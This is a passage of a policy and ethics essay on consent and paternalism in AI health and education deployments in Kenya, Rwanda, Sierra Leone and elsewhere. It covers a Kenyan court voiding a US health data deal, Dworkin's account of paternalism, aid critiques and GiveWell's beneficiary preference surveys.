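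When a phone is shared, a husband may tap "I agree" while registering his handset, though his wife is the one asking the questions. His agreement doesn't count as her consent. A chatbot could ask again before discussing a private topic, but some of the women in Lahore had relatives who read their messages, and those relatives would learn from a consent request about contraception that the subject had come up. For such users, a general notice at the start and an easy way to delete chats may be safer.

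Both the Penda trial and the Rwandan recordings relied on written consent. Someone who cannot read the form depends entirely on whoever explains it, and may sign to avoid embarrassment. A form in Kinyarwanda helps only those who can read Kinyarwanda or hear the form read aloud.

Because the whole class used the tutor, a pupil in Port Loko who refused to use Gemini would have needed another lesson at the same time, in schools that are short of teachers. Without that lesson, she could join in or sit idle for half of her maths time. Schools teach many things without asking each child, and a ministry can reasonably choose a tutor as it chooses a textbook. Unlike a textbook, however, the tutor records what pupils write. A school could make the lesson compulsory and still let families refuse the recording, if the software allows it.

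A clinician who depends on her salary can't freely refuse a tool her employer wants her to use, so it would be misleading to call her use of it consent. The trial asked clinical officers for written consent. In the earlier study, Korom and colleagues describe asking clinicians to consent only to an anonymous survey, while Penda ranked and coached them and its managers could see the inputs and outputs of more than 8,000 model calls a day. An employer can usually decide what software its staff use, but a clinician in this position needs protections other than consent, such as a rule that managers will not punish her for rejecting advice when she records a medical reason.

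### When a government agrees for everyone

Governments took part in most of these projects, and their approval can be mistaken for their citizens' approval. A legal dispute in Kenya, involving far more data than any of the studies, has tested the assumption that the two are the same.

In December 2025, Kenya and the United States signed a health agreement worth $2.45 billion, with $1.6 billion from the United States and the rest from Kenya. It replaced programmes that the American aid agency had run until its closure, and it came with a separate agreement on sharing data. The health agreement mainly covered diseases such as HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, not AI tools. According to ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026), civil society groups sued, arguing that the public had no say and that the data provisions violated Kenyans' rights.

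The High Court suspended the deal on 19 December 2025. allAfrica's *Kenya: Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal let it go ahead in October 2026 while the case continued. The appeal judges feared that a longer suspension could interrupt treatment and cause deaths. On 8 December 2026, Justice Patricia Nyaundi of the High Court declared both agreements void with immediate effect and refused the government's request for a 30-day delay.

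KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026), a notice from a Kenyan health rights group, reports that the court found the Kenya-US health funding deal unconstitutional because it breached requirements on public participation, transparency and accountability. The judge held that the deal was not a treaty but was still binding, and that the executive cannot commit Kenyans to such an agreement without meaningful public participation. *Court declares Kenya US health funding deal unconstitutional* (2026), from the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, puts more weight on medical privacy. The government could fix a fault in the process by consulting the public and signing the same terms again, but it would have to change the terms if they themselves violate privacy.

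The petitioners' worries match the conditions for valid consent quite closely. In Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026), the Consumer Federation of Kenya argues that Kenyan courts and regulators could not recall or oversee the data once they were abroad, which would deny patients the freedom to withdraw. Petitioners also feared that American drug laboratories would use the data, according to The Citizen's *Court declares US-Kenya health deal unconstitutional* (2026), and activists warned that patients' HIV status could be exposed.

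The United States replies that the data are anonymised, a point its envoy Carla Benini made two weeks before the ruling (The Rio Times, *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal*, 2026). JURIST's commentary *Kenya’s Health Data Deal With the US* (2026) finds the basic safeguards adequate. For example, the United States had to tell Kenya about any breach within the time set by Kenyan law. But the commentary faults the agreement for ignoring AI's ability to infer hidden facts from data. Software that combines age, district, clinic and treatment dates could do what the neighbour did in the example of the twins, for millions of records at once.

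The Court of Appeal's concern is just as real, because a person who takes HIV drugs every day may object to the data agreement and still need the drugs next week. Kenya's government was in a similar position to the patient with only one clinic in reach. It had recently lost much of its American aid and had few other places to find $1.6 billion. If the money had been separate from the data, the government could have accepted the money and negotiated over the data.

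The ruling could affect AI projects too. If Kenya's government signed a binding agreement to join Horizon1000, for example, opponents could cite the judgment and ask when the public was consulted. It is unclear whether the judgment would apply to a contract between a private clinic chain and a software company, because such a contract binds only those two parties.

### Other ways of asking

Longer forms would probably not help much. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015) pooled 103 studies of people in clinical trials around the world. About three-quarters of participants understood that they could leave at any time, but only about half understood that their treatment was chosen at random. AI adds unfamiliar ideas, such as a model in another country that processes the notes and may or may not keep them.

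Spoken consent suits people who read with difficulty. A receptionist at a clinic like Penda's might say, "A computer program checks what the clinician writes and can warn her about mistakes. She decides what to do. We remove your name before the notes go to a company abroad. You can say no and still be seen." The receptionist would then ask the patient to explain in her own words who makes the decision, where the notes go and what happens if she refuses. A wrong answer would show the receptionist what to explain again, whereas a signature wouldn't show whether the patient had understood. A recording could prove that the conversation took place, but it would also be more data to protect.

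If asking for consent takes 45 seconds a patient, a chain with 1,000 visits a day would spend 12.5 hours of staff time daily by asking at every visit. Asking at the first visit, and again only if the supplier or the use of the data changes, would take far less time.

**Community consent** means that a village meeting, patients' group or elected body decides whether a clinic or school should have the tool at all. It suits decisions that individuals cannot make separately, such as which tool a whole class uses, and a group can hire an expert to read the contract. But the people with the most at stake may not speak. A young wife who needs her mother-in-law's permission to rest is unlikely to contradict her at a public meeting about a contraception chatbot. Community consent should therefore allow the clinic to offer the tool, but each person should still be able to refuse it.

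**An opt-out** includes everyone who does not object. It is cheap to run and keeps people who would never return a form. But silence is evidence of agreement only if people know they can object. Patients in Penda's earlier study could withdraw their data until 15 days after it ended, but nobody had asked them to consent to that particular study, so many may not have known about it. An opt-out is reasonable for a program that checks notes within a patient's own care, if staff tell patients about it aloud and can switch it off. It is a bad way to collect recordings of visits or send identifiable records abroad, because a person who finds out late cannot undo it.

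## Are these deployments paternalistic?

Calling an AI project in a poor country paternalistic may mean that it overrides people's choices for their own good, or that outsiders treat them as unable to choose well. A project can do one without the other. For example, a foundation that never asks villagers what they want may still leave them free to ignore the tools it provides. A clinic may run software on patients' notes without telling them, even if it otherwise respects them.

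### What counts as paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggests that one party acts paternalistically towards another if three things are true:

- The act interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy.
- The other has not consented to it.
- The only reason for it is a belief that it will do the other good.

Interference includes forcing people, lying to them, imposing requirements on them and withholding information they have a right to. A person who does not know about an act has not consented to it, even if they have not refused it.

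| Act | Interference? | Consent? | Whose good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charity offers a pregnant woman a chatbot | No, if she can ignore it and still get care | She chooses whether to use it | Hers |
| A clinic runs AI on her notes without telling her | Only if she has a right to know | No | Mostly hers |
| A school puts AI lessons in the timetable | Yes | Sometimes, from parents and pupils | Pupils' |
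| A clinic makes its clinicians acknowledge red alerts | Yes | As a condition of the job | Patients' |
| A foundation will pay for AI but not for nurses | Probably not | The government signs | Citizens', and perhaps a supplier's |

By these conditions, offering a tool is rarely paternalistic, requiring one often is, and making one the default falls in between. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a "nudge" as a way of arranging choices that predictably changes people's behaviour without removing any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. Automatic enrolment in a pension is an example, as long as employees can easily leave.

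Some apparent defaults in the AI projects are requirements, because users cannot change them. Penda's clinicians can ignore AI Consult's advice but cannot stop it from checking their notes, and Google kept Guided Learning switched on in every pupil's account.

Under the condition about motive, some questionable projects don't count as paternalistic. OpenAI and Google gain customers and experience when clinics and schools use their models, so the belief that a deployment will benefit users is seldom the only reason for it. That hardly excuses these projects, since imposing a tool on people to win a market is worse than imposing it for their benefit. Dworkin also asks whether the word "only" in the condition is too strict.

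### Patients and pupils

The clearest candidate for paternalism towards patients is in the official guidelines behind a chatbot like ASHABot, which Ramjee and colleagues warned may play down the side effects of contraceptives. If officials left out a side effect because they thought women would make better choices without knowing about it, that would meet all three conditions for paternalism. If they left it out to reach a population target, it would not be paternalism, but it would wrong the women at least as much.

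Advice that corrects a mistake is easier to defend. Dworkin describes a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. A "soft" paternalist would stop him to find out whether he knows about the damage, and let him cross if he does. A "hard" paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knows. The advice recommended earlier for Meena, the woman who decided on a home birth, is milder than either, because the health worker explains the danger without stopping her.

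John Stuart Mill put the burden of proof on whoever interferes with a sane adult, but with a child the burden falls on whoever objects to the interference. Guided Learning seldom gives a pupil the answer she asks for. If she wants to pass the exam and wrongly thinks that copying answers will help, the tutor interferes only with her means, which Dworkin calls weak paternalism. If she just wants to finish and go outside, the tutor overrides her aim, which he calls strong paternalism. Schools do both every day. But justifying the interference by the pupil's own good requires evidence that she benefits, and in Port Loko the pupils who started furthest behind gained little.

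### Professionals and governments

Red alerts are not paternalistic towards clinicians, though clinicians can reasonably find them intrusive. Penda interrupts a clinician to protect the patient, who has not agreed to receive the wrong drug. Similarly, a rule against polluting a river protects the people downstream rather than the factory owner.

An adult patient may know the risks of an antibiotic and still want it. An alert that blocks the prescription to protect that patient is what Dworkin calls impure paternalism, because it restricts the clinician for the good of someone who would have accepted the risk. If the alert is instead meant to slow the spread of resistant infections, it is not paternalistic.

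Dworkin describes a father who doubts one child's financial sense and so leaves the money to another child, to spend in the first one's interests. This does not seem to interfere with the first child's liberty, because the child has no legal claim to the money. A health ministry likewise has no legal claim to the Gates Foundation's money, so a grant that can be spent only on AI probably does not meet the interference condition, even if the ministry finds it condescending.

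Some philosophers define paternalism more widely. *Internal and External Paternalism* counts interference with a person's decision-making as paternalism, including acts that show indifference to her values. Even under this definition, a tied grant is paternalistic only if it interferes with the ministry's decisions. Interference is more plausible when the grant also takes up the ministry's own staff and clinics, or when the ministry has just lost other aid and cannot afford to refuse.

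In *Private virtues, public vices*, the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that paternalism is presumptively wrong, which gives philanthropists reason to avoid and minimise it without ruling it out. On this view, a foundation needs a good reason for each decision it keeps to itself. A limited budget is a good reason to restrict a programme to health, but it does not explain why a ministry may choose between two AI models and yet may not fund a nurse instead.

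### Easterly and Deaton on aid

In *The real cause of poverty in the world*, an extract from *The Tyranny of Experts*, the economist William Easterly attacks what he calls the "technocratic illusion", the belief that poverty is a technical problem with technical solutions such as fertiliser or antibiotics. He names the Gates Foundation among those who hold it. His example is Mubende in Uganda, where a World Bank forestry project was supposed to reduce poverty, but soldiers burned farmers' homes. The farmers lacked rights rather than expertise. Easterly argues that experts make this lack of rights worse by lending power and legitimacy to the state that carries out their plans.

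None of the AI projects resembles Mubende, but a milder version of the criticism fits some. Horizon1000 treats the problem as a shortage of health workers rather than patients' inability to hold public clinics accountable. An AI assistant may correct a nurse's prescription without making it easier for patients to complain about her. Kenyan civil society groups did use their rights when they challenged the health deal with the United States and won.

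The charge of paternalism is weaker against Penda, a private clinic chain whose patients can go elsewhere. Easterly favours a system in which people reward whoever solves their problems, and Penda is closer to that than a ministry is. He also admits that some countries have developed without individual rights. And a mother with a feverish baby needs a correct diagnosis today, whether or not her country protects her rights.

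Angus Deaton, another economist, is more concerned with taxes. He argues that a government has to listen to its citizens when it needs their money, but can neglect them if it lives on aid. In *How do we improve governance in poor countries?* (2015), he points out that aid often exceeds half of public spending in the most dependent countries, which are mostly in Africa. He grants that health aid has kept many people alive, but thinks poor countries' health services cannot be run from abroad forever.

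Deaton's argument depends on the size of the funding, and Horizon1000's $50 million, spread over several countries, is far too little to free any government from depending on its taxpayers. AI grants matter to his argument mainly as part of a larger pattern of foreign funding. They could also have the same effect on a smaller scale if a clinic's managers come to care more about the funder's measures than about their patients.

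Deaton accused Rwanda's government of using health care for mothers and children to win aid and ignore its people's wishes. Agnes Binagwaho, then Rwanda's health minister, replied on her blog, Dr. Agnes (2015), in *Angus Deaton's Cartoonish Moral Calculus*. She asked whether he thought Rwandans did not want good health, or would be more democratic if their government neglected it. In her view, Deaton was the one who assumed moral superiority, since his theory implied that Africans did not love their children. She answers the insult better than the argument, because a government can care about children and still escape scrutiny. But her reply is a reminder that a critic of paternalism can also speak over the people concerned.

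Economists also dispute the evidence. Brookings' *Angus Deaton, his Nobel Prize, and foreign aid* cites Paul Collier's estimate that aid added about one percentage point a year to the growth of the poorest billion people's economies over 30 years.

The closure of the American aid agency in 2025 is a harsh test of whether less aid makes governments more accountable. Social Income, a charity that gives cash, reports that Zambia's president, Hakainde Hichilema, called the closure "long overdue" and said it would force his country to do what it should have been doing. The Financial Times' *Aid Cuts Offer Opportunity for Poorer Nations* (2025) agreed that donors had in some cases undermined the social contract between governments and citizens, but it also cited a forecast of 14 million additional deaths by 2030 if the cuts remain.

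So far there is little sign of the benefit. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, finds that African governments' recent reforms happened despite the cuts rather than because of them. IZA World of Labor's *Seen from space* estimates that by September 2025 the closure had pushed about 2.7 million more people into acute food crisis, and that the effect was roughly 14 times larger in the less democratic half of Africa. A year or two is too short to judge a theory about how states develop, but sudden cuts evidently do the most immediate harm in the places whose governments Deaton most wanted to change.

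### Would cash be better?

A donor who wants to avoid paternalism could give people money. The charity GiveDirectly gives cash to very poor households and lets them spend it as they like. In *Philanthropy vs. Charity*, Saunders-Hastings (2015) praises GiveDirectly for treating recipients as competent and calls it a useful baseline for judging other philanthropy. A donor who keeps control should be able to explain why without relying on distrust of the recipients.

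Funders provide AI tools rather than cash partly because the money, divided among individuals, would be too little to buy a shared service. Horizon1000's budget comes to $50,000 for each of its 1,000 clinics. If a clinic serves 10,000 people, that is $5 per person. A family could buy medicine or a schoolbook with $5, but not a nurse's services or a better record system. People would have to pool their money to buy those, which requires the kind of organisation that a health service already provides.

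Some of the benefit of health care and schooling goes to other people, as when a vaccinated child does not infect the neighbours. Economists often call both public goods, though a private clinic can turn away anyone who does not pay. Patients also have trouble judging what they are buying. Deaton notes that private doctors in India, many of them unqualified, give patients the injections, drips and antibiotics they think they want. People with more cash could buy more of these treatments.

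These arguments work better for clinics than for phones or AI subscriptions. A family can judge for itself whether a phone or a subscription is worth the price, so it is harder to justify giving out either one instead of the money. In *Reply*, the philosopher Peter Singer adds that most health charities face little conflict between people's welfare and their wishes, because people generally want to be healthy. That is true of a malaria drug, but less clearly true of a chatbot about contraception.

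Deaton also rejects cash as a solution. He expects it to help recipients in the short run but leave them without an effective government. So one critic of an aid project may want a cash transfer to each household, while another critic of the same project wants a health ministry that answers to voters.

### Asking recipients what they value

Donors can also keep control of the money but use recipients' values to decide how to spend it. GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities, has to compare programmes that prevent deaths with programmes that raise incomes. It used to rely on the median of its staff's judgements. In 2019 it paid IDinsight, a research company, to ask roughly 1,820 poor people in Kenya and Ghana instead.

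*Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Community leaders ranked local households by wealth, the researchers checked the ranking, and interviewers spoke to a randomly chosen man or woman in each poor household. Respondents lived on an average of $329 a year. About 94% of the people approached completed the interview.

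One set of questions concerned the respondent's own money. Interviewers described a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years and a medicine that would cut this to 15. They asked how much the person would pay for it, in instalments. According to GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019), the average was about $204 for a child under five and $169 for anyone older. Dividing by the reduction in risk gives the value of preventing one death:

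$204 ÷ 0.005 = $40,800, and $169 ÷ 0.005 = $33,800

The other set put respondents in the funder's position. Programme A might save six young children and give $1,000 to each of five families, while programme B might save five children and give $1,000 to each of ten. Choosing A meant valuing one more child's life above an extra $5,000 for the community. The interviewers then kept raising the amount of cash to see when respondents would switch.

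IDinsight turned both sets of answers into "moral weights". The table shows the number of people whose consumption a programme would have to double for a year to do as much good as preventing one death.

| Whose judgement | Child under five | Older person |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Respondents, paying for medicine | 143 | 118 |
| Respondents, choosing programmes | 318 | 167 |

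The respondents put much more weight on saving lives, especially young children's, than GiveWell had. About 38% chose saving a child over every amount of cash offered, up to $10 million, and some said that life is sacred and has no price. Only 8% always chose the cash.

The answers are less reliable than they look. Only about 34% of respondents knew that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than a risk of 2 in 1,000, which is worse than guessing. IDinsight therefore based the medicine results on the 62% who showed a basic grasp of the maths. Even so, people would not pay proportionally more for a medicine that prevented twice as many deaths. If they had offered the same $204 for a reduction of 10 in 1,000, the estimated value of a child's life would have been half as high. Respondents may also have overstated what they would pay to avoid seeming callous, since people in poor countries often pay little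 for preventive medicine in practice.

In 2025, GiveWell paid for further pilots in Kenya and India. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that new techniques for getting more realistic answers did not make the answers more consistent. About a quarter of the Kenyan sample still refused to trade a child's life for any number of cash payments. Nearly everyone also refused to give up a young woman's access to family planning for cash. This is some evidence that contraception is not only a foreign donor's priority, though wanting access is different from wanting to be persuaded by a chatbot. IDinsight now recommends trying group discussion as well as surveys.

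Sources disagree about how much power the survey shifted. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* suggests that GiveWell, which directed $397 million in 2024, may be among the most democratic private foundations. IDinsight has an interest in saying so, because it sells the surveys. GiveWell wrote that it did not believe the results were a true and credible set of preferences. It based 60% of its 2020 weights on donors' answers, 10% on a staff member's earlier weights and 30% on a standard measure of years of life lost, which served partly as a stand-in for the survey. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* reports that by January 2025 it valued preventing a young child's death at 116 doublings of consumption. That is much closer to the medicine answers than its earlier value of 47, but GiveWell still decided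 how much the respondents' views should count.

The survey suggests that poor people care more about health than many advocates of cash assume, which someone could use to defend AI in clinics. But the interviewers told respondents that the programme would save lives, and no trial has yet shown that an AI assistant does. The survey also offered only the options that interested GiveWell. A funder of AI could use the same method to ask whether people would prefer a clinic with a new tool or one with a shorter queue.

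### Colonial patterns and two-tier care

Critics of AI also worry about who builds the technology. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac look for patterns in AI that resemble those of colonialism, such as companies testing systems on people with little legal protection. Their examples include Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on elections in Nigeria and Kenya before its work in Britain and the United States made it notorious. They want people in powerful institutions to learn from those at the margins, instead of only teaching them.

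One practical test of paternalism is whether a developer would offer the same tool on the same terms in its own country. AI tutors pass at least part of this test, because American pupils use them too. It is more doubtful that a clinical assistant would pass if patients do not know about it. OpenAI presented Penda's rollout as a template for others, so Penda's patients helped demonstrate a product that may later earn money elsewhere.

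Adam and Lester call the danger in schools "AI neocolonialism", meaning dependence on tools that companies in rich countries build in dominant languages and with foreign assumptions. In Mali, the organisation RobotsMali tried to write children's stories in Bambara with ChatGPT and got nonsense. It then generated stories in English and French and translated them, but the stories were so European that human editors had to rework them. The project produced more than 180 books at a fraction of the usual cost. This benefit depended on Malians who could reject what the model wrote.

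Adam and Lester want teachers to act as cultural gatekeepers, with the authority to change or refuse AI material. They admit that this adds to teachers' work and that institutions must support them. Without that support, underpaid teachers end up correcting a foreign company's product for free.

Neocolonialism is a different charge from paternalism. A company may seek profit rather than anyone's good, and a ministry may freely sign a contract that makes its schools dependent on the company. Consent therefore weakens the charge of paternalism much more than it eases the worry about dependence.

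Another fear, which Basu raises about PreA, the Chinese chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist, is that poor patients will be left with software while richer ones still see doctors. Such a tool is most attractive where clinicians are scarcest, and if it spreads without safeguards, people there could end up dealing mainly with an algorithm. In the trial, higher-income patients did not report that doctors were significantly more attentive with PreA, which Basu treats as an early warning to watch how its benefits differ between groups. Basu considers co-design the best available defence but wants hospitals to keep measuring fairness after launch.

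A helpful sign-language tool can become a cheap substitute for human interpreters. Researchers at Maseno University in Kenya built a program that turns spoken English into signing by an animated figure, using data from 48 deaf teachers and 400 deaf pupils. In a school with no interpreter, it could let a deaf child follow a lesson. But Adam and Lester warn that governments may come to prefer such software to interpreters even where mistakes are serious, and that poorer deaf people would bear most of the harm.

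The same software can thus narrow one gap and widen another, depending on whether it adds to the staff or replaces them. A ministry could require a minimum number of human clinicians or interpreters, but this would not help a place that has none and cannot hire any.

### The strongest replies

For many people, the realistic alternative to an AI tool is no expert at all. Okolue, a Nigerian-trained pharmacist who now works in AI and marketing, writes in *Researchers in Africa are using AI* that Nigeria has one pathologist per 500,000 people, against a global average of one per 25,000. Judging software against a pathologist therefore means comparing it with a service that most of these patients will never receive. A two-tier system may also be better for people in the lower tier than a system that gives them nothing.

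This reply is strongest for tools that work without a clinician, but the evidence for those tools is the weakest. AI Consult and PreA both assisted clinicians who were already there, so trials of tools like these do not show that a patient would be safe using AI on a phone without a clinician.

Local people also asked for some of these tools. Penda was using electronic advice before it adopted an LLM. Rwanda's technology minister had her own list of uses for AI, and teachers in Port Loko wanted Gemini in more classes. Adam and Lester report that Hodari, an AI assistant for Kenyan teachers, has agreements with two of the country's largest teachers' associations. Okolue wants African countries to own their models, keep important data at home and pay for AI through national health insurance instead of relying on endless donor pilots. Dismissing all of this as foreign imposition would be condescending.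 In *USAID looked like an act of generosity. But it wasn't*, Joseph Maina similarly criticizes portrayals of Africa as a passive object of Western decisions.

Requests from ministers and teachers' associations weaken the charge that foreigners are overriding a government, but they do much less to weaken the charge that a government is overriding its citizens.

Withholding a useful tool can also be paternalistic. Suppose Rwanda's government wants an AI assistant, and a foreign ethics board persuades the developer to block the country because it fears Rwandans will trust the software too much. The board interferes with the government's decision without its consent and for Rwandans' own good. Blocking the tool meets Dworkin's conditions for paternalism more clearly than the original offer did.

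The reply does not work against a funder who declines to pay. If Rwanda has no claim on a foundation's money, a foundation that refuses to fund AI interferes no more than one that refuses to fund anything else. A ministry that asks for a trial before it lets software advise the public is not being paternalistic either, since a faulty tool could harm people who never chose it. The reply is strongest against critics who want to stop a willing clinic from using a tool that has passed reasonable tests.

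### One clinic, one budget

Suppose a clinic has five clinicians who each handle 5,000 visits a year, or 25,000 in all. A donor offers it $6,000 a year. At the $0.04 per patient that Penda's trial reported, the AI model would cost $1,000 a year. Assume that upkeep, internet and coaching take the other $5,000, and that the $6,000 could instead pay for a sixth clinician. Real costs will vary a lot.

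The trial's best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients with the AI assistant. That would be 125 fewer a year here, with a range from 325 fewer to 25 more.

The sixth clinician could see 5,000 people whom the clinic now turns away. To match 125 fewer failures, her care would have to prevent a similarly bad outcome for one in 40 of them (125 ÷ 5,000 = 2.5%). That seems likely if many of them are seriously ill and have nowhere else to go. If the clinic turns nobody away, she would instead give each patient about two more minutes in an 11-minute visit. The trials of AI tools do not show how much that would help.

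Supporters of the AI assistant have a reasonable case in a clinic where everyone gets seen but clinicians make many mistakes, though critics have the better case where people queue all morning and go home untreated. The answer also depends heavily on the cost of the internet, records and coaching that the assistant needs. If the clinic already had these, the assistant would cost only $1,000, which would pay for two months of the clinician's time, or about 833 visits. Her care would then have to prevent a bad outcome for 15% of those patients to do as well as the assistant.

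If no clinician will move to a remote village for $6,000, the choice is between a tool for the community health worker and no such help. The argument that patients would otherwise have no expert is strongest there, but the estimate of 125 fewer failures no longer applies, because it is based on trained clinical officers with laboratories and pharmacies.

The calculation also leaves out what patients want. Some would accept a few more errors to be home by noon, while others would wait all day for a more careful diagnosis. The donor cannot learn this from the trial, but the clinic could ask its patients.

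If the donor lets the clinic spend the $6,000 on either the assistant or the clinician and the clinic picks the assistant, it is hard to call the donor paternalistic. If the donor instead offers $6,000 in credits for one company's model, the clinic will probably accept because free software is better than nothing, so its acceptance would not show whether it would rather have had the clinician.
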